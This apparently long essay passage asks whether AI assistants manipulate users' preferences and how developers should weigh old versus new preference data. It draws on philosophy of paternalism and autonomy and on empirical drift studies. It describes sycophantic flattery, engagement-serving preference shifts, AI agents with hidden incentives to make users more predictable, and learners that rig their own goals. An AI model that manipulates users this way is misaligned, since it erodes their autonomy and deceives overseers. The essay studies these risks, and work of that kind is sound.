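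Soft paternalism could justify telling users that their tastes have moved toward the assistant's, or letting them compare its answers with an older version's, though giving information normally isn't paternalistic at all. *Moral Change or Noise?* similarly suggests following people's current preferences about who should receive a kidney, while showing them where their answers have been inconsistent. But if users learn about the shift and still prefer the new style, soft paternalism requires the developer to respect their preference, so a permanent anchor would need a stronger justification.

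What people want the assistant for also matters. Gerald Dworkin calls paternalism weak if it interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, and strong if it overrides the ends. Flattery poorly serves someone who asks for comments on a short story to become a better writer, even if they enjoy it, so an anchor that reduces the flattery helps with their own goal. If they only want to feel good about the story, the anchor overrides what they want, which is much harder to defend.

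The third reply is that an anchor is only one weight among several. Bob's payoffs show how little power a small one may have. Suppose the reward function gives 20% of its weight to original Bob and 80% to converted Bob, and that their numbers are on the same scale. Conspiracy content then scores

$$0.2(-100) + 0.8(100) = 60$$

and doing nothing scores

$$0.2(10) + 0.8(-100) = -78$$

With a 20% anchor, converted Bob still gets his conspiracy theories, and he would keep getting them until original Bob's share rose to about 65%. The anchor therefore does little to override the current preferences of people who have changed this sharply, but it also gives them little protection.

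The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also supports giving the past some weight. In his view, a rational choice should combine the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite this view to criticize assistants that learn only from the past. It counts equally against assistants that ignore the past entirely, at least when the past values are those of the person making the choice.

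Still, 20% of the training data can have a large effect over time. In the earlier model with lasting shifts, the 20% anchor determines how far people's preferences eventually move, and it slows every kind of change equally.

Even if training on earlier preferences is paternalistic, it isn't necessarily wrong. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin argues that Mill's appeal to good consequences supports only a presumption against interference, and that his appeal to the absolute value of free choice still allows some paternalism. The presumption might be fairly easy to overcome if the interference only makes answers about cars slightly longer.

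### Advance directives in dementia

Medicine has a much older version of this dispute. In an advance directive, people say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Sometimes a patient with dementia seems content with the kind of life they rejected in their directive.

The best-known case is Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and a medical student who met her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked people to imagine that, while healthy, she had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* discusses a version in which she then catches pneumonia.

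Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should follow the directive. Under a principle he called *precedent autonomy*, a competent person's right to decide extends to what happens after they lose competence, even if they later want something different. He thought overriding the directive would make her life as a whole worse, because she was competent when she decided what kind of life she wanted.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She writes in *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) that some supporters of directives want the law to recognize advance requests to withhold ordinary food, not just medical treatment.

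Old preference data are a poor match for Margo's directive, because people who have come to like brisk answers are still competent adults. If the two were alike, Ronald Dworkin's argument would seem to favour an anchor and Dresser's would seem to favour current users. But Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the ability to reconsider, and he would not object to a healthy person tearing up a directive. To use precedent autonomy to override users' current preferences, a developer would have to claim that its assistant had damaged their judgment as badly as dementia does, and keeping some old data would be a strange response to such damage.

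Dresser's argument doesn't fully apply here either, because Margo's contentment came from her illness rather than from the doctors deciding whether to treat her. In the suspected loop, the company that decides how much weight to give people's new preferences also made the product that changed them, and it may profit from the change. If a care home had trained its residents to enjoy the cheapest meals, their enjoyment would still matter, but the home would be badly placed to cite it as a reason for serving those meals more often.

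Doctors also have to either treat Margo or not, whereas a developer can give old judgments a tenth or a fifth of the weight. The all-or-nothing arguments on each side are therefore little help in deciding what a moderate weight should be.

The largest difference is that Margo wrote her own directive. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that even a person's own directive has weak authority if severe dementia has left her with only weak psychological connections to the person who signed it. Others reject that argument, and *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* defends precedent autonomy against Dresser's objection that Margo has become a new person. But both sides are arguing about how strongly one stage of Margo's life is connected to another, and an assistant's user has no such connection to an annotator who compared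 two answers in 2021.

### Tying oneself to the mast

Self-binding avoids the problem of lost competence. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. They keep him tied up on his own instructions, so it is odd to call them paternalistic.

Carroll and colleagues give an everyday example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant overrides what she wants now if it follows her first request, but fails as a safeguard if it follows her second.

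Training can make the conflict worse. Suppose developers trained Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. By the time she asks for fast food, she may feel no guilt and be happy with how the assistant has treated her. The Alice who made the first request would be horrified. The case for holding her to that request is stronger than if she had changed her mind after learning something new about her health, but deciding which preference changes an assistant should resist requires a separate test of legitimacy.

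An anchor could work like Odysseus's ropes if users asked for one. Someone might tell an assistant, "I want blunt comments on my writing, even if I start to enjoy praise." If the assistant later held them to that request, it would be acting with their consent, at least until they withdrew it. Carroll and colleagues note that people with weak self-control often turn to others to hold them to their plans. They say an AI system could do this more reliably than people can for themselves, assuming they can't switch it off. Alice can switch it off or order from another app, so an anchor would only weakly constrain her.

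Pooled preference data have almost none of the features that make self-binding acceptable. Odysseus knew which temptation was coming, chose the restraint himself and said when it should end. The raters of 2021 were comparing answers about cars and recipes, and most had no idea that a company might use their choices to restrain anyone. The people affected would mostly be strangers rather than the raters themselves.

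Defenders could appeal instead to what users *would* agree to. Gerald Dworkin describes a view on which paternalism is justified if all of us would accept it, given suitable knowledge and motives. We might agree to compulsory seat belts, for example, because we know we tend to undervalue future benefits. People who understood the suspected loop might likewise agree to some protection against it, but that agreement doesn't extend to whichever dataset a developer happens to have kept. They would probably want to know how large the anchor was, which year it came from, who the raters were and how to opt out.

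A more modest use of the old judgments doesn't require giving the raters any authority over today's users. It treats the judgments as evidence of what people preferred before the assistant could influence them, and so of what today's users might have preferred without it. On this view, the judgments' weight should depend on how good that evidence is. The evidence would be strong for stable preferences, such as whether people like having errors pointed out, and weak for preferences that would have changed by now anyway. It would also weaken as the judgments aged, so never reducing their share of the training data would become harder to justify every year.

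## Which preference changes count as legitimate

Suppose raters used to prefer blunt comments on their writing and now prefer gentle ones. They may have learned that beginners often give up after harsh criticism, in which case their old judgments are out of date. But if the assistant has got them used to praise, their new judgments are suspect. The records would look the same in both cases.

Any policy for retaining preference data implies a view of which changes are legitimate. A developer who trains only on the latest judgments accepts every change as learning, while one who trains only on the first batch rejects every change as damage. An anchor slows legitimate and illegitimate changes alike. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. A single retention policy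 could do both if raters have changed for good reasons on one subject and bad reasons on another.

Ammann uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do, to describe how something came about. A voter can accept that a candidate won fairly and still think the candidate is terrible. Similarly, a change in someone's preferences can be legitimate even if the new preference is unwise. Legitimacy may also come in degrees. This definition suits a developer who would rather not decide which preferences are good for people.

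Some philosophers doubt that looking at how a preference formed is enough to judge whether it is legitimate. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes Khader's view that preferences formed under oppression are a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives, not because the people who hold them lack autonomy. A developer that followed Khader would need its own account of flourishing, which would again invite the charge of paternalism.

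### Beliefs, familiarity and taste

Some apparent changes in preference are changes in something else. Three raters might stop choosing the careful answer about the old car and start choosing the one that says to replace it.

The first person has read that repairs have become much more expensive. Her beliefs have changed, but she still wants sound advice about money. The second has learned that the assistant can ask for the mileage and do the sums itself, so an answer that stops at "it depends on the mileage" now seems lazy to him. He has become more familiar with what AI can do. The third has come to like short answers, and only her taste has changed.

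A developer could tell these apart by giving earlier raters the missing information. If they switch after hearing the repair prices, the later raters probably changed their beliefs, and the developer would then need to check whether those beliefs are true. If they switch after seeing what the current assistant can do, their old judgments are out of date, and the change is not a result of manipulation.

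Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, distinguishes experiences that change what people know from those that change what they care about, but argues that in the most important cases the first change brings about the second. Preferences can also shift without new information. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, suggests that spending time with a friend can change our priorities without teaching us anything new about the value of friendship.

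### Four changes to judge

Philosophers have proposed many standards for telling good preference changes from bad ones. Five seem relevant to preference data, and they lead to different judgments about the following cases.

- *Cited sources.* The assistant starts linking to its sources. Users follow some of the links, catch a few mistakes, and come to prefer answers that have them.
- *Flattery.* The assistant praises every draft it sees, and ordinary comments begin to seem cold.
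- *Personal talk.* Users find the assistant easier to talk to than their friends and come to prefer it for personal matters, as some participants in OpenAI's 28-day study did.
- *A prejudice.* A user who distrusts immigrants argues about it with the assistant over several evenings and ends up dropping the view.

The last case is plausible. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which brief conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

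### Reasons and control

A natural test is whether the change came through reasons and true information, without deception or pressure. The users who learned to value sources pass easily. The user who dropped the prejudice passes if the assistant's facts were right, but not if it invented statistics, even when the result is welcome.

The main objection is that people acquire most of their tastes without reasons. Howard mentions parents who keep serving unfamiliar food in the hope that their children will come to like it as much as pizza. People who move to a new city also pick up some of their new friends' values, and few people would call that manipulation.

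Ammann's account avoids this objection because it bases legitimacy on how much control people had over the change. Daniel suspects he is missing something in jazz, so he goes to concerts for weeks until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. No one argued either of them into loving jazz, but Daniel could have slowed down or stopped at any point. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many jazz videos, is harder to judge. Finley could have closed the app, but never set out to like jazz, and the system was built to make money for a company.

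Most users of an assistant are probably closer to Finley than to Daniel or Elsa. They can stop whenever they like, but only if they notice what is happening.

The philosopher Ben Colburn calls an influence on a preference covert if it could no longer explain the preference once the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience wants ice cream and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. Anyone who learns about the advertisements will either find their own reason for wanting ice cream or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

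An influence isn't covert merely because people haven't noticed it. A user may not know why she likes links to sources, but she could find out and still like them. Much of the appeal of praise, by contrast, depends on believing that the work earned it. If users learned that every draft gets the same praise, they would probably enjoy it less, and a developer could test this.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Wanting ice cream, for example, is harmless. But a test of legitimacy doesn't have to show that the preference itself is bad, since the complaint may be about what the cinema did. The developer's narrower concern is that a judgment is weak evidence of what a rater wants if the rater would withdraw it on learning what caused it.

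Honest arguments can raise a similar worry when an AI system selects them for their effect. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information. Suppose the assistant picked its arguments about immigrants because they work on men in their fifties. The user might feel manipulated even if every argument were true. Under Colburn's test, the change was not covert if the arguments still convince him after he learns how the assistant chose them.

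The process test does not clearly show whether a change in users' preference for personal talk is legitimate. Users may have learned that an assistant is patient and available at three in the morning, but they may also have slipped into a habit that nobody chose.

### Being glad afterwards

We could also ask people whether they approve of how they have changed. Gerald Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a bet that children will one day see the wisdom of what their parents made them do. Parents who insist on piano lessons are making that bet, and a developer could similarly bet that its users will come to approve of how they have changed.

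However, all four changes would probably pass this test. Howard retells a story about an old French circus clown who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The father might have correctly predicted that his son would be grateful, but that did not justify breaking his legs.

Howard also discusses a case from the political philosopher John Rawls. A psychiatrist considers a treatment that would make a patient give up a philosophical belief and later approve of having been treated. The patient may approve only because she has had the treatment, which would explain her approval but not justify the treatment.

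Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He thinks so only because he can't have them, and Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive. It is therefore hard to use the fox's opinion to justify keeping the grapes from him, even though he loses nothing by going without them if all that matters is satisfying his wants.

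The idea of adaptive preferences fits personal conversations with an assistant better than it fits flattery. Someone who confides in an assistant for so long that their friendships lapse, and then says that friends were always hard work, sounds a lot like the fox who calls the grapes he can't reach sour. However, users of the sycophantic assistant in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues spent no less time with other people, so friendship was still available to them. Flattery doesn't take any options away, since users can still ask for candid comments. It is more like Rawls's case, because the influence itself leads users to approve of it.

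Howard doesn't want to ignore later approval entirely, partly because all our values have some cause. Rawls's patient might come to have good reasons of her own for her new belief. Howard instead compares the attitudes that each available choice would produce. If the clown's father leaves his son's legs alone, the son will be glad of that too, and nobody will have to wonder whether he is just making the best of fewer options. The comparison therefore favours leaving them alone. Howard doesn't compare how glad each version of the son would be, because the father's choice changes the values by which his son judges it.

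Often the comparison doesn't settle anything. Howard argues that a deaf child whose parents are deciding about cochlear implants could grow up to be glad of either choice, and reasonably so. The parents then have to decide on other grounds.

With flattery too, users may approve of whichever assistant they have had, valuing a candid one for its candour or a flattering one for its warmth. To favour the first group's judgment, a developer would need a reason to distrust the second group's approval, based on how that approval arose. Asking people afterwards whether they approve is therefore not much use without some version of the process test.

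### Agreeing beforehand

If an influence can distort whether people later approve of how they changed, it seems better to ask them beforehand. Few would agree to become dependent on praise, so flattery fails this test. Most would probably be happy to become more careful about evidence.

The main objection comes from Paul's work. Imagine Dracula gives you one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already become vampires are delighted, but they tell you that you have to be one to understand why. You can't know what it would be like, and it would permanently change what you care about. Your friends' recommendations may not help, since the bite could have changed what they want.

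Paul's main real example is parenthood. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that neither choosing to have a child nor choosing to stay childless is rational if the choice rests on imagining what having a child would be like. So people who refuse a change they can't assess are no better informed than if they had consented to it. Tomašev and colleagues draw on this work to argue that anchoring people to their current values may cut them off from experiences that often change values.

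This probably doesn't apply to most of what raters judge. Paul points out that we can usually try small new experiences, such as an unfamiliar food, and move on if we don't like them. Raters can do the same with links to sources and short answers.

Personal talk is closer to Paul's cases, although the change may come too gradually for anyone to make a decision about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can change people in small steps. Sharing a smile, a coffee or a dinner isn't transformative, but decades later the relationship has changed both people in ways they could not have imagined. Someone could likewise agree to every conversation with an assistant without ever considering whether they want to end up preferring it to their friends.

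Critics of Paul reply that new experiences usually resemble old ones closely enough for people to make a reasonable guess about what they will be like. Anyone who has kept a diary or talked to a therapist has some idea of what confiding in an assistant might be like. Howard adds that people can learn from others who have already changed, even if they can't imagine the change themselves. But in this case those others already prefer the assistant, so their advice has the same weakness as the vampires'.

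In the prejudice case, the user thinks he is right about immigrants before the discussion, so he would refuse to change. If his refusal made the change illegitimate, the test would rule out some of the best changes people make.

The best reply is to ask people whether they accept the method of change instead of the result. Someone with a prejudice may agree that he would want to change his mind if he had the facts wrong. If he agrees to honest discussion, that agreement would cover losing his prejudice through it, but not a change produced by indiscriminate praise. However, this again makes legitimacy depend mostly on the process.

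### Learning where a preference came from

Another possible test is to tell people how they came to have a preference and see whether they still want it. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, argues that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how it developed would make them disavow it. In one of Christman's examples, a devoted revolutionary discovers that she is devoted only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she had forgotten. If she would then reject her devotion, it isn't fully her own.

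The person's attitude to the trait matters, not her attitude to its history. People can think their parents were too strict and still accept how they themselves turned out. A person is alienated from a trait, in Christman's sense, if she feels constrained by it and wants to resist it or get rid of it. Her reflection also has to be free of anything that fixes its result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that never let her raise questions.

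Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an earlier version of the theory, from 1991. The test in that version is whether the person resisted the desire as it developed, or would have resisted if they had paid attention. The two versions could give different results for flattery. A writer might have resisted if she had noticed herself coming to like praise, but now that she likes it, she may see nothing to disown.

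In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) objects that Christman's condition is ambiguous. It could rule out every kind of alienation or only the deep kind, and the second reading is too weak. In the 2009 version that Quante discusses, a person fails the condition only if they feel and judge that the trait can't be part of an acceptable story of their life. Very few people would feel this way about enjoying praise. Most would feel a bit foolish on learning that the assistant praises everybody, but only a demanding version of the condition would count that feeling as failing it.

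A deeper difficulty is that people have to reflect with the minds they now have. Christman discusses Jude, from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but convinces himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her. Reflection can also do damage. A husband may be shaken to learn that his wife has been reconsidering their marriage, even if she has decided to stay. Excluding drugs and torture doesn't solve the problem for AI assistants, because an assistant that has taught someone to care more about comfort than candour may have changed the standards they would use to judge the change.

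Christman replies that the reflection can be hypothetical and take one trait at a time, so nobody has to examine their whole self from outside. Christman also argues that we should treat people as the representatives of their own values even when they don't know themselves well. Quante prefers to build the whole theory on a "default-and-challenge" structure, in which, roughly, people count as autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

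Quante's approach seems the most practical for a developer, who could accept changes in raters' preferences by default and look for grounds to challenge particular ones. Coming to value sources would withstand such a challenge, and so would dropping the prejudice, since people usually hold a view more firmly when they learn that it came from good evidence. Users would probably disagree about personal talk.

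### Who benefits

A preference change can be challenged as illegitimate if it benefits whoever caused it. We already apply this reasoning to a doctor who recommends a clinic she owns. A growing preference for flattery or personal talk fails this test, since both give users a reason to come back. A growing preference for links to sources is harder to challenge this way, because links may send people to other websites and expose the assistant's errors. The loss of a prejudice is also harder to challenge, because the developer gains nothing obvious from it.

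The interested party may be an AI agent rather than a person or a company. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make their users' preferences more predictable. Training could then favour a change that nobody at the company wanted.

As a strict rule, this test would be far too broad. Piano teachers earn money from pupils who come to love the piano. Almost anything that makes an assistant more useful also benefits its developer, including links if they make people trust the assistant more. The test is also too narrow, because people with nothing to gain can do great harm. The clown's father might have acted only for his son's sake, and an assistant's overshoot may be an accident that benefits nobody.

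The test works better for assigning the burden of proof. A developer that profits from a change should have to show that the change is legitimate. It could do so by showing that it would have acted the same way against its own interests, for example by keeping the links after they had reduced use of the assistant.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies each test in its simplest form.

| Test | Cited sources | Flattery | Personal talk | Prejudice |
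|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came through reasons and true information | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass, if the facts were right |
| People approve afterwards | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| People would have agreed beforehand | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Fail |
| People would keep it on learning its history | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Pass |
| Doesn't serve whoever caused it | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

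Only the change toward cited sources passes every test, and no change fails them all. The prejudice case fails only if we ask the user in advance about the result, and that failure is better evidence against that test than against the change. Flattery clearly passes only the later-approval test, which is the easiest to satisfy.

Personal talk is the hardest to classify. It clearly fails only the test of who benefits, which gives good grounds for suspicion but is a poor way to confirm or dismiss it. Some users may have found a real source of support, while others have drifted away from their friends. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat all these users' judgments as corrupted, or to treat them all as the result of learning.

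The process test seems the most important of the five, because asking people before or after a change works well only if we also know how the change happened. It is also hard to apply, because a developer has to find out what the assistant did to people as well as what they now prefer.

### What a dataset can show

A developer can begin to examine who benefits from a preference change using preference data alone. Without knowing anything about individual raters, the developer can see which way their judgments have moved and check whether a shift in that direction also increases use of the assistant.

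The process test needs more than the raters' choices, which don't show whether the assistant gave them reasons, told them the truth or simply praised everything. If raters also use the assistant and have agreed to let the developer look at their conversations, those conversations may show this.

People can like a new kind of answer without approving of how they came to like it, so their recent judgments don't show that they approve of the change. Howard imagines a parent who bets a child's college fund on slot machines and wins. The child may be happy with the money and still think the bet was wrong.

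Old judgments, similarly, don't show whether a rater would object to her preferences changing. A rater who chose blunt comments in 2021 showed what she liked then, but nobody asked whether she would mind coming to like gentler ones.

To apply Christman's test, a developer would have to explain to people how the assistant may have influenced them and ask whether they stand by their new preferences. It could do this with a sample of raters. If most of those who had come to like praise disowned the preference, the developer would have reason to distrust recent judgments about praise in general, but it could still trust the same raters' judgments about sources.

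## Ways to keep old data without freezing preferences

Without training on old judgments, a developer can still use them to detect a change in preferences, estimate how much of it the assistant caused, and ask raters whether they stand by their new preferences. Other methods give the assistant a training target that changes as people learn but not as the assistant influences them.

### Old judgments as a test set

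The simplest change is to use the earliest judgments as a test instead of as training data. In each round, the developer asks current raters to judge some of the original pairs of answers. If 80% chose the careful answer about the car in 2021 and 68% choose it now, the 12-point gap triggers a review. Training continues on current judgments during the review.

The pairs have to stay the same because people's prompts change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that prompts shift notably over time on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models.

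A developer could avoid paying for new ratings by checking how well a reward model fitted to one period's judgments predicts another's, but accuracy can be so low that this check would constantly signal a change in preferences. Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on batches collected after the ones in the training data. Accuracy was about 55–60% on one type of chat data and 50–55% on another, where guessing would get 50%. They attribute the weaker result to the changing nature of interactive conversations.

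It could also miss a real change. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a preference dataset, and the accuracy of reward models trained on it fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Even when the old and new labels cover identical pairs, the developer needs to know how much disagreement is normal. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the original labels in a public Anthropic dataset only 56.1% of the time. But Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with the annotators only 63% of the time, so Wu's result may not reflect a big change in preferences.

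*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to running such a test at scale. It uses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and length only reduced the rise to 1.57 points.

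By contrast, when people chose between the two answers, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. Reward models learn mostly from such choices, so the result is mildly reassuring. But it is about which model people preferred, and is little evidence about style. If the two models in a pair were equally brisk, a growing taste for brisk answers would not change the stronger model's share.

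Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly rise from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same with a fixed set of reference pairs. However, subtracting the drift amounts to judging new answers by the standards of 2023, so it would reintroduce an anchor in another form.

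### A panel with little exposure

To find out what caused a gap on the test set, the developer needs a comparison panel of people whom the assistant has hardly influenced.

Suppose 80% of both groups chose the careful answer at the start. A year later, 68% of regular users and 75% of the panel choose it. Users moved 12 points and the panel moved 5, so about 7 points are attributable to exposure if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That assumption can hold even if the groups start with different preferences, but it fails if busy people take up assistants sooner and are also losing patience with long answers for other reasons.

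With 500 people in each group at each date, each judging one pair, the estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. Cutting the margin to 3.7 points takes 2,000 people per group.

The assistant may also influence the panel indirectly, through emails and articles that AI helped to write. If 2 of the panel's 5 points came from this influence, the assistant's real effect on users would be 9 points.

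People with no exposure to AI are becoming hard to find. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment at Middlebury College in spring 2025, when over 80% of its students had adopted AI. The researchers could bar some participants from using AI for a task, but they couldn't undo their earlier experience with it.

People who are new to one AI product may have used others. On Chatbot Arena, newcomers' first recorded votes on the same pair of models also became harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. The study identifies voters by network address, so some of these newcomers may have voted before. Chen and colleagues think later newcomers have higher standards because they have used better AI elsewhere. A company that recruits its panel from people who have never used its assistant could therefore get people whose tastes a competitor's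 assistant has changed.

Paying regular AI users to stop for a month wouldn't make them an unexposed panel. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study, found that among students who worked without AI, confidence in their writing varied substantially with how much they usually relied on it. Students who had AI help reported anxiety when the researchers reduced that help. The study recommends measuring people's usual reliance on AI and grouping them by it.

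A realistic panel would therefore consist of light users, and comparing them with regular users would understate the effect. If light users had a third of the regular users' exposure and the effect were proportional to exposure, the 7-point difference would be only two thirds of the full effect of 10.5 points. No developer appears to have published results from a panel like this.

### Asking former raters again

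Neither the test set nor the panel shows why people changed. The developer could ask the 2021 raters to judge the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. It could then show each rater both judgments, ask which one they stand by, and record their reasons. One rater might mention the price of repairs, and another might say that long answers now annoy her.

Many reversals will not reflect a real change in preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged the same pairs of answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated.

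Random switches should mostly cancel out, though. If 22 of 100 raters switch from the careful answer to the brisk one and 10 switch the other way, the net movement is 12 points. The interviews should then focus on what the 22 say that the 10 don't.

People's explanations of their choices may not be reliable. In Wu's experiment, participants chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Venus shines as a bright star in the morning sky. The next page instead showed the other answer, which calls the morning star both a planet and "the brightest object in the night sky aside from the moon and the sun", and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

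If people will defend a choice they rejected a minute ago, they will probably defend whatever an old record attributes to them. A developer could measure this by giving some raters a false record and telling them afterwards that it was false. If 60% stood by their real judgments from 2021 and 55% stood by invented ones, their endorsement would carry almost no information. Showing raters both judgments without saying which is older might help. The interview could also change people's preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

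Finding the raters is another problem. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 132 completed all five sessions, although the study lasted no more than two weeks. They also described how they had made their decisions, and the researchers call for more methods that collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

### A baseline that moves

A developer can try to estimate what people would want now if the system had never influenced them, rather than what they used to want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method for doing this with systems that choose content for a feed.

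1. Train a model on records of what the recommender showed people and what they chose, so that it can estimate their preferences at each point.
2. Use the model to simulate how those preferences would develop under a different recommender, including one that picks items at random.
3. Train the new recommender to choose items that people would value under several versions of their preferences.

The researchers call the changes under random recommendations *natural preference shifts*, and use them as a rough substitute for having no recommender. At each step, the new recommender maximizes

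$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

where $r$ is how much the chosen item is worth under a given set of preferences. These are the user's current preferences $u_t$, their initial ones $u_0$, and the ones they would have by now under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1 in the experiments.

They tested the method on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they held certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. The table shows the total value of the chosen items for recommenders that plan ahead.

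| Preferences used to value the items | Current preferences only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained only on current preferences drove users' preferences into one small region, where users liked items they would originally have found worthless. Adding the other two terms reduced the value under current preferences by about 30% but greatly improved the other two scores. Some improvement was inevitable because the researchers trained the second recommender on the same three scores they used to evaluate it.

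In practice, a developer would have to simulate users with a model learned from data. The added terms still helped in that case, but the learned model overestimated the sum of the three scores for the recommender trained without those terms, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method also penalizes harmless change, since no list of safe shifts will be complete. For example, it would penalize a recommender for introducing someone to a subject they came to love. They also expect real users to be more complicated than their simulated ones.

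An assistant has no good equivalent of random recommendations, because random text is useless. The comparison panel could supply the baseline instead. In the car example, the developer would train toward the panel's current 75%, which includes the change from outside causes, rather than the old 80% or the users' 68%.

The earlier model with lasting shifts shows how much this could help. Suppose the assistant overshoots by 1, the pull is 0.1, and people also change by 0.05 per round on their own. Without an assistant, they would move 2.5 in 50 rounds.

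| Training data | Total movement | AI-induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| First batch only | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| 20% earliest, 80% newest | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Latest only | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Preferences without the assistant | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Training on the first batch keeps people's preferences behind where they would otherwise be, and the gap keeps growing. With the moving baseline, the AI-induced shift settles at 1, no matter how fast preferences are changing for other reasons. An imperfect baseline still limits the shift, though the limit is higher. It rises only to 1.25 if the panel picks up a fifth of the users' AI-induced shift, but to 2 if the panel picks up half.

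However, this baseline leaves out everything good that people learned from the assistant. Users who came to value cited sources by using the assistant would get fewer than they now want. Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to natural shifts in their later work on Bob and Derek, arguing that relying on them means giving up on helping people improve beyond where they would have ended up anyway.

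### Goals the assistant can't influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define a learning process as *uninfluenceable* if the goal a system learns from people depends only on facts that the system's actions can't change.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who decides on a career by asking one parent. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who adopts that goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who adopts that goal instead. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process *riggable*.

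In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the process is *unriggable*, but the choice of parent can still determine the answer.

In one experiment, a simulated child moved around a small grid, and each move reduced its score by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary learner asked neither and went straight for the banker's money. Without an answer, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it expected a reward of 5 from the money, which was worth 10 under the banker goal. The stethoscope was worth only 1 under the doctor goal. The learner scored −0.1 when judged by the correct goal. A learner whose goal was whatever the mother *would* say if asked went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

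The second learner illustrates a general method, which is to define the goal by what people would say if the system followed some fixed default behaviour:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $\mu$ is the world, $\pi_0$ is the default behaviour, and $h$ is a sequence of events that could follow from $\pi_0$. The formula doesn't include the system's actual behaviour, so that behaviour can't affect the result.

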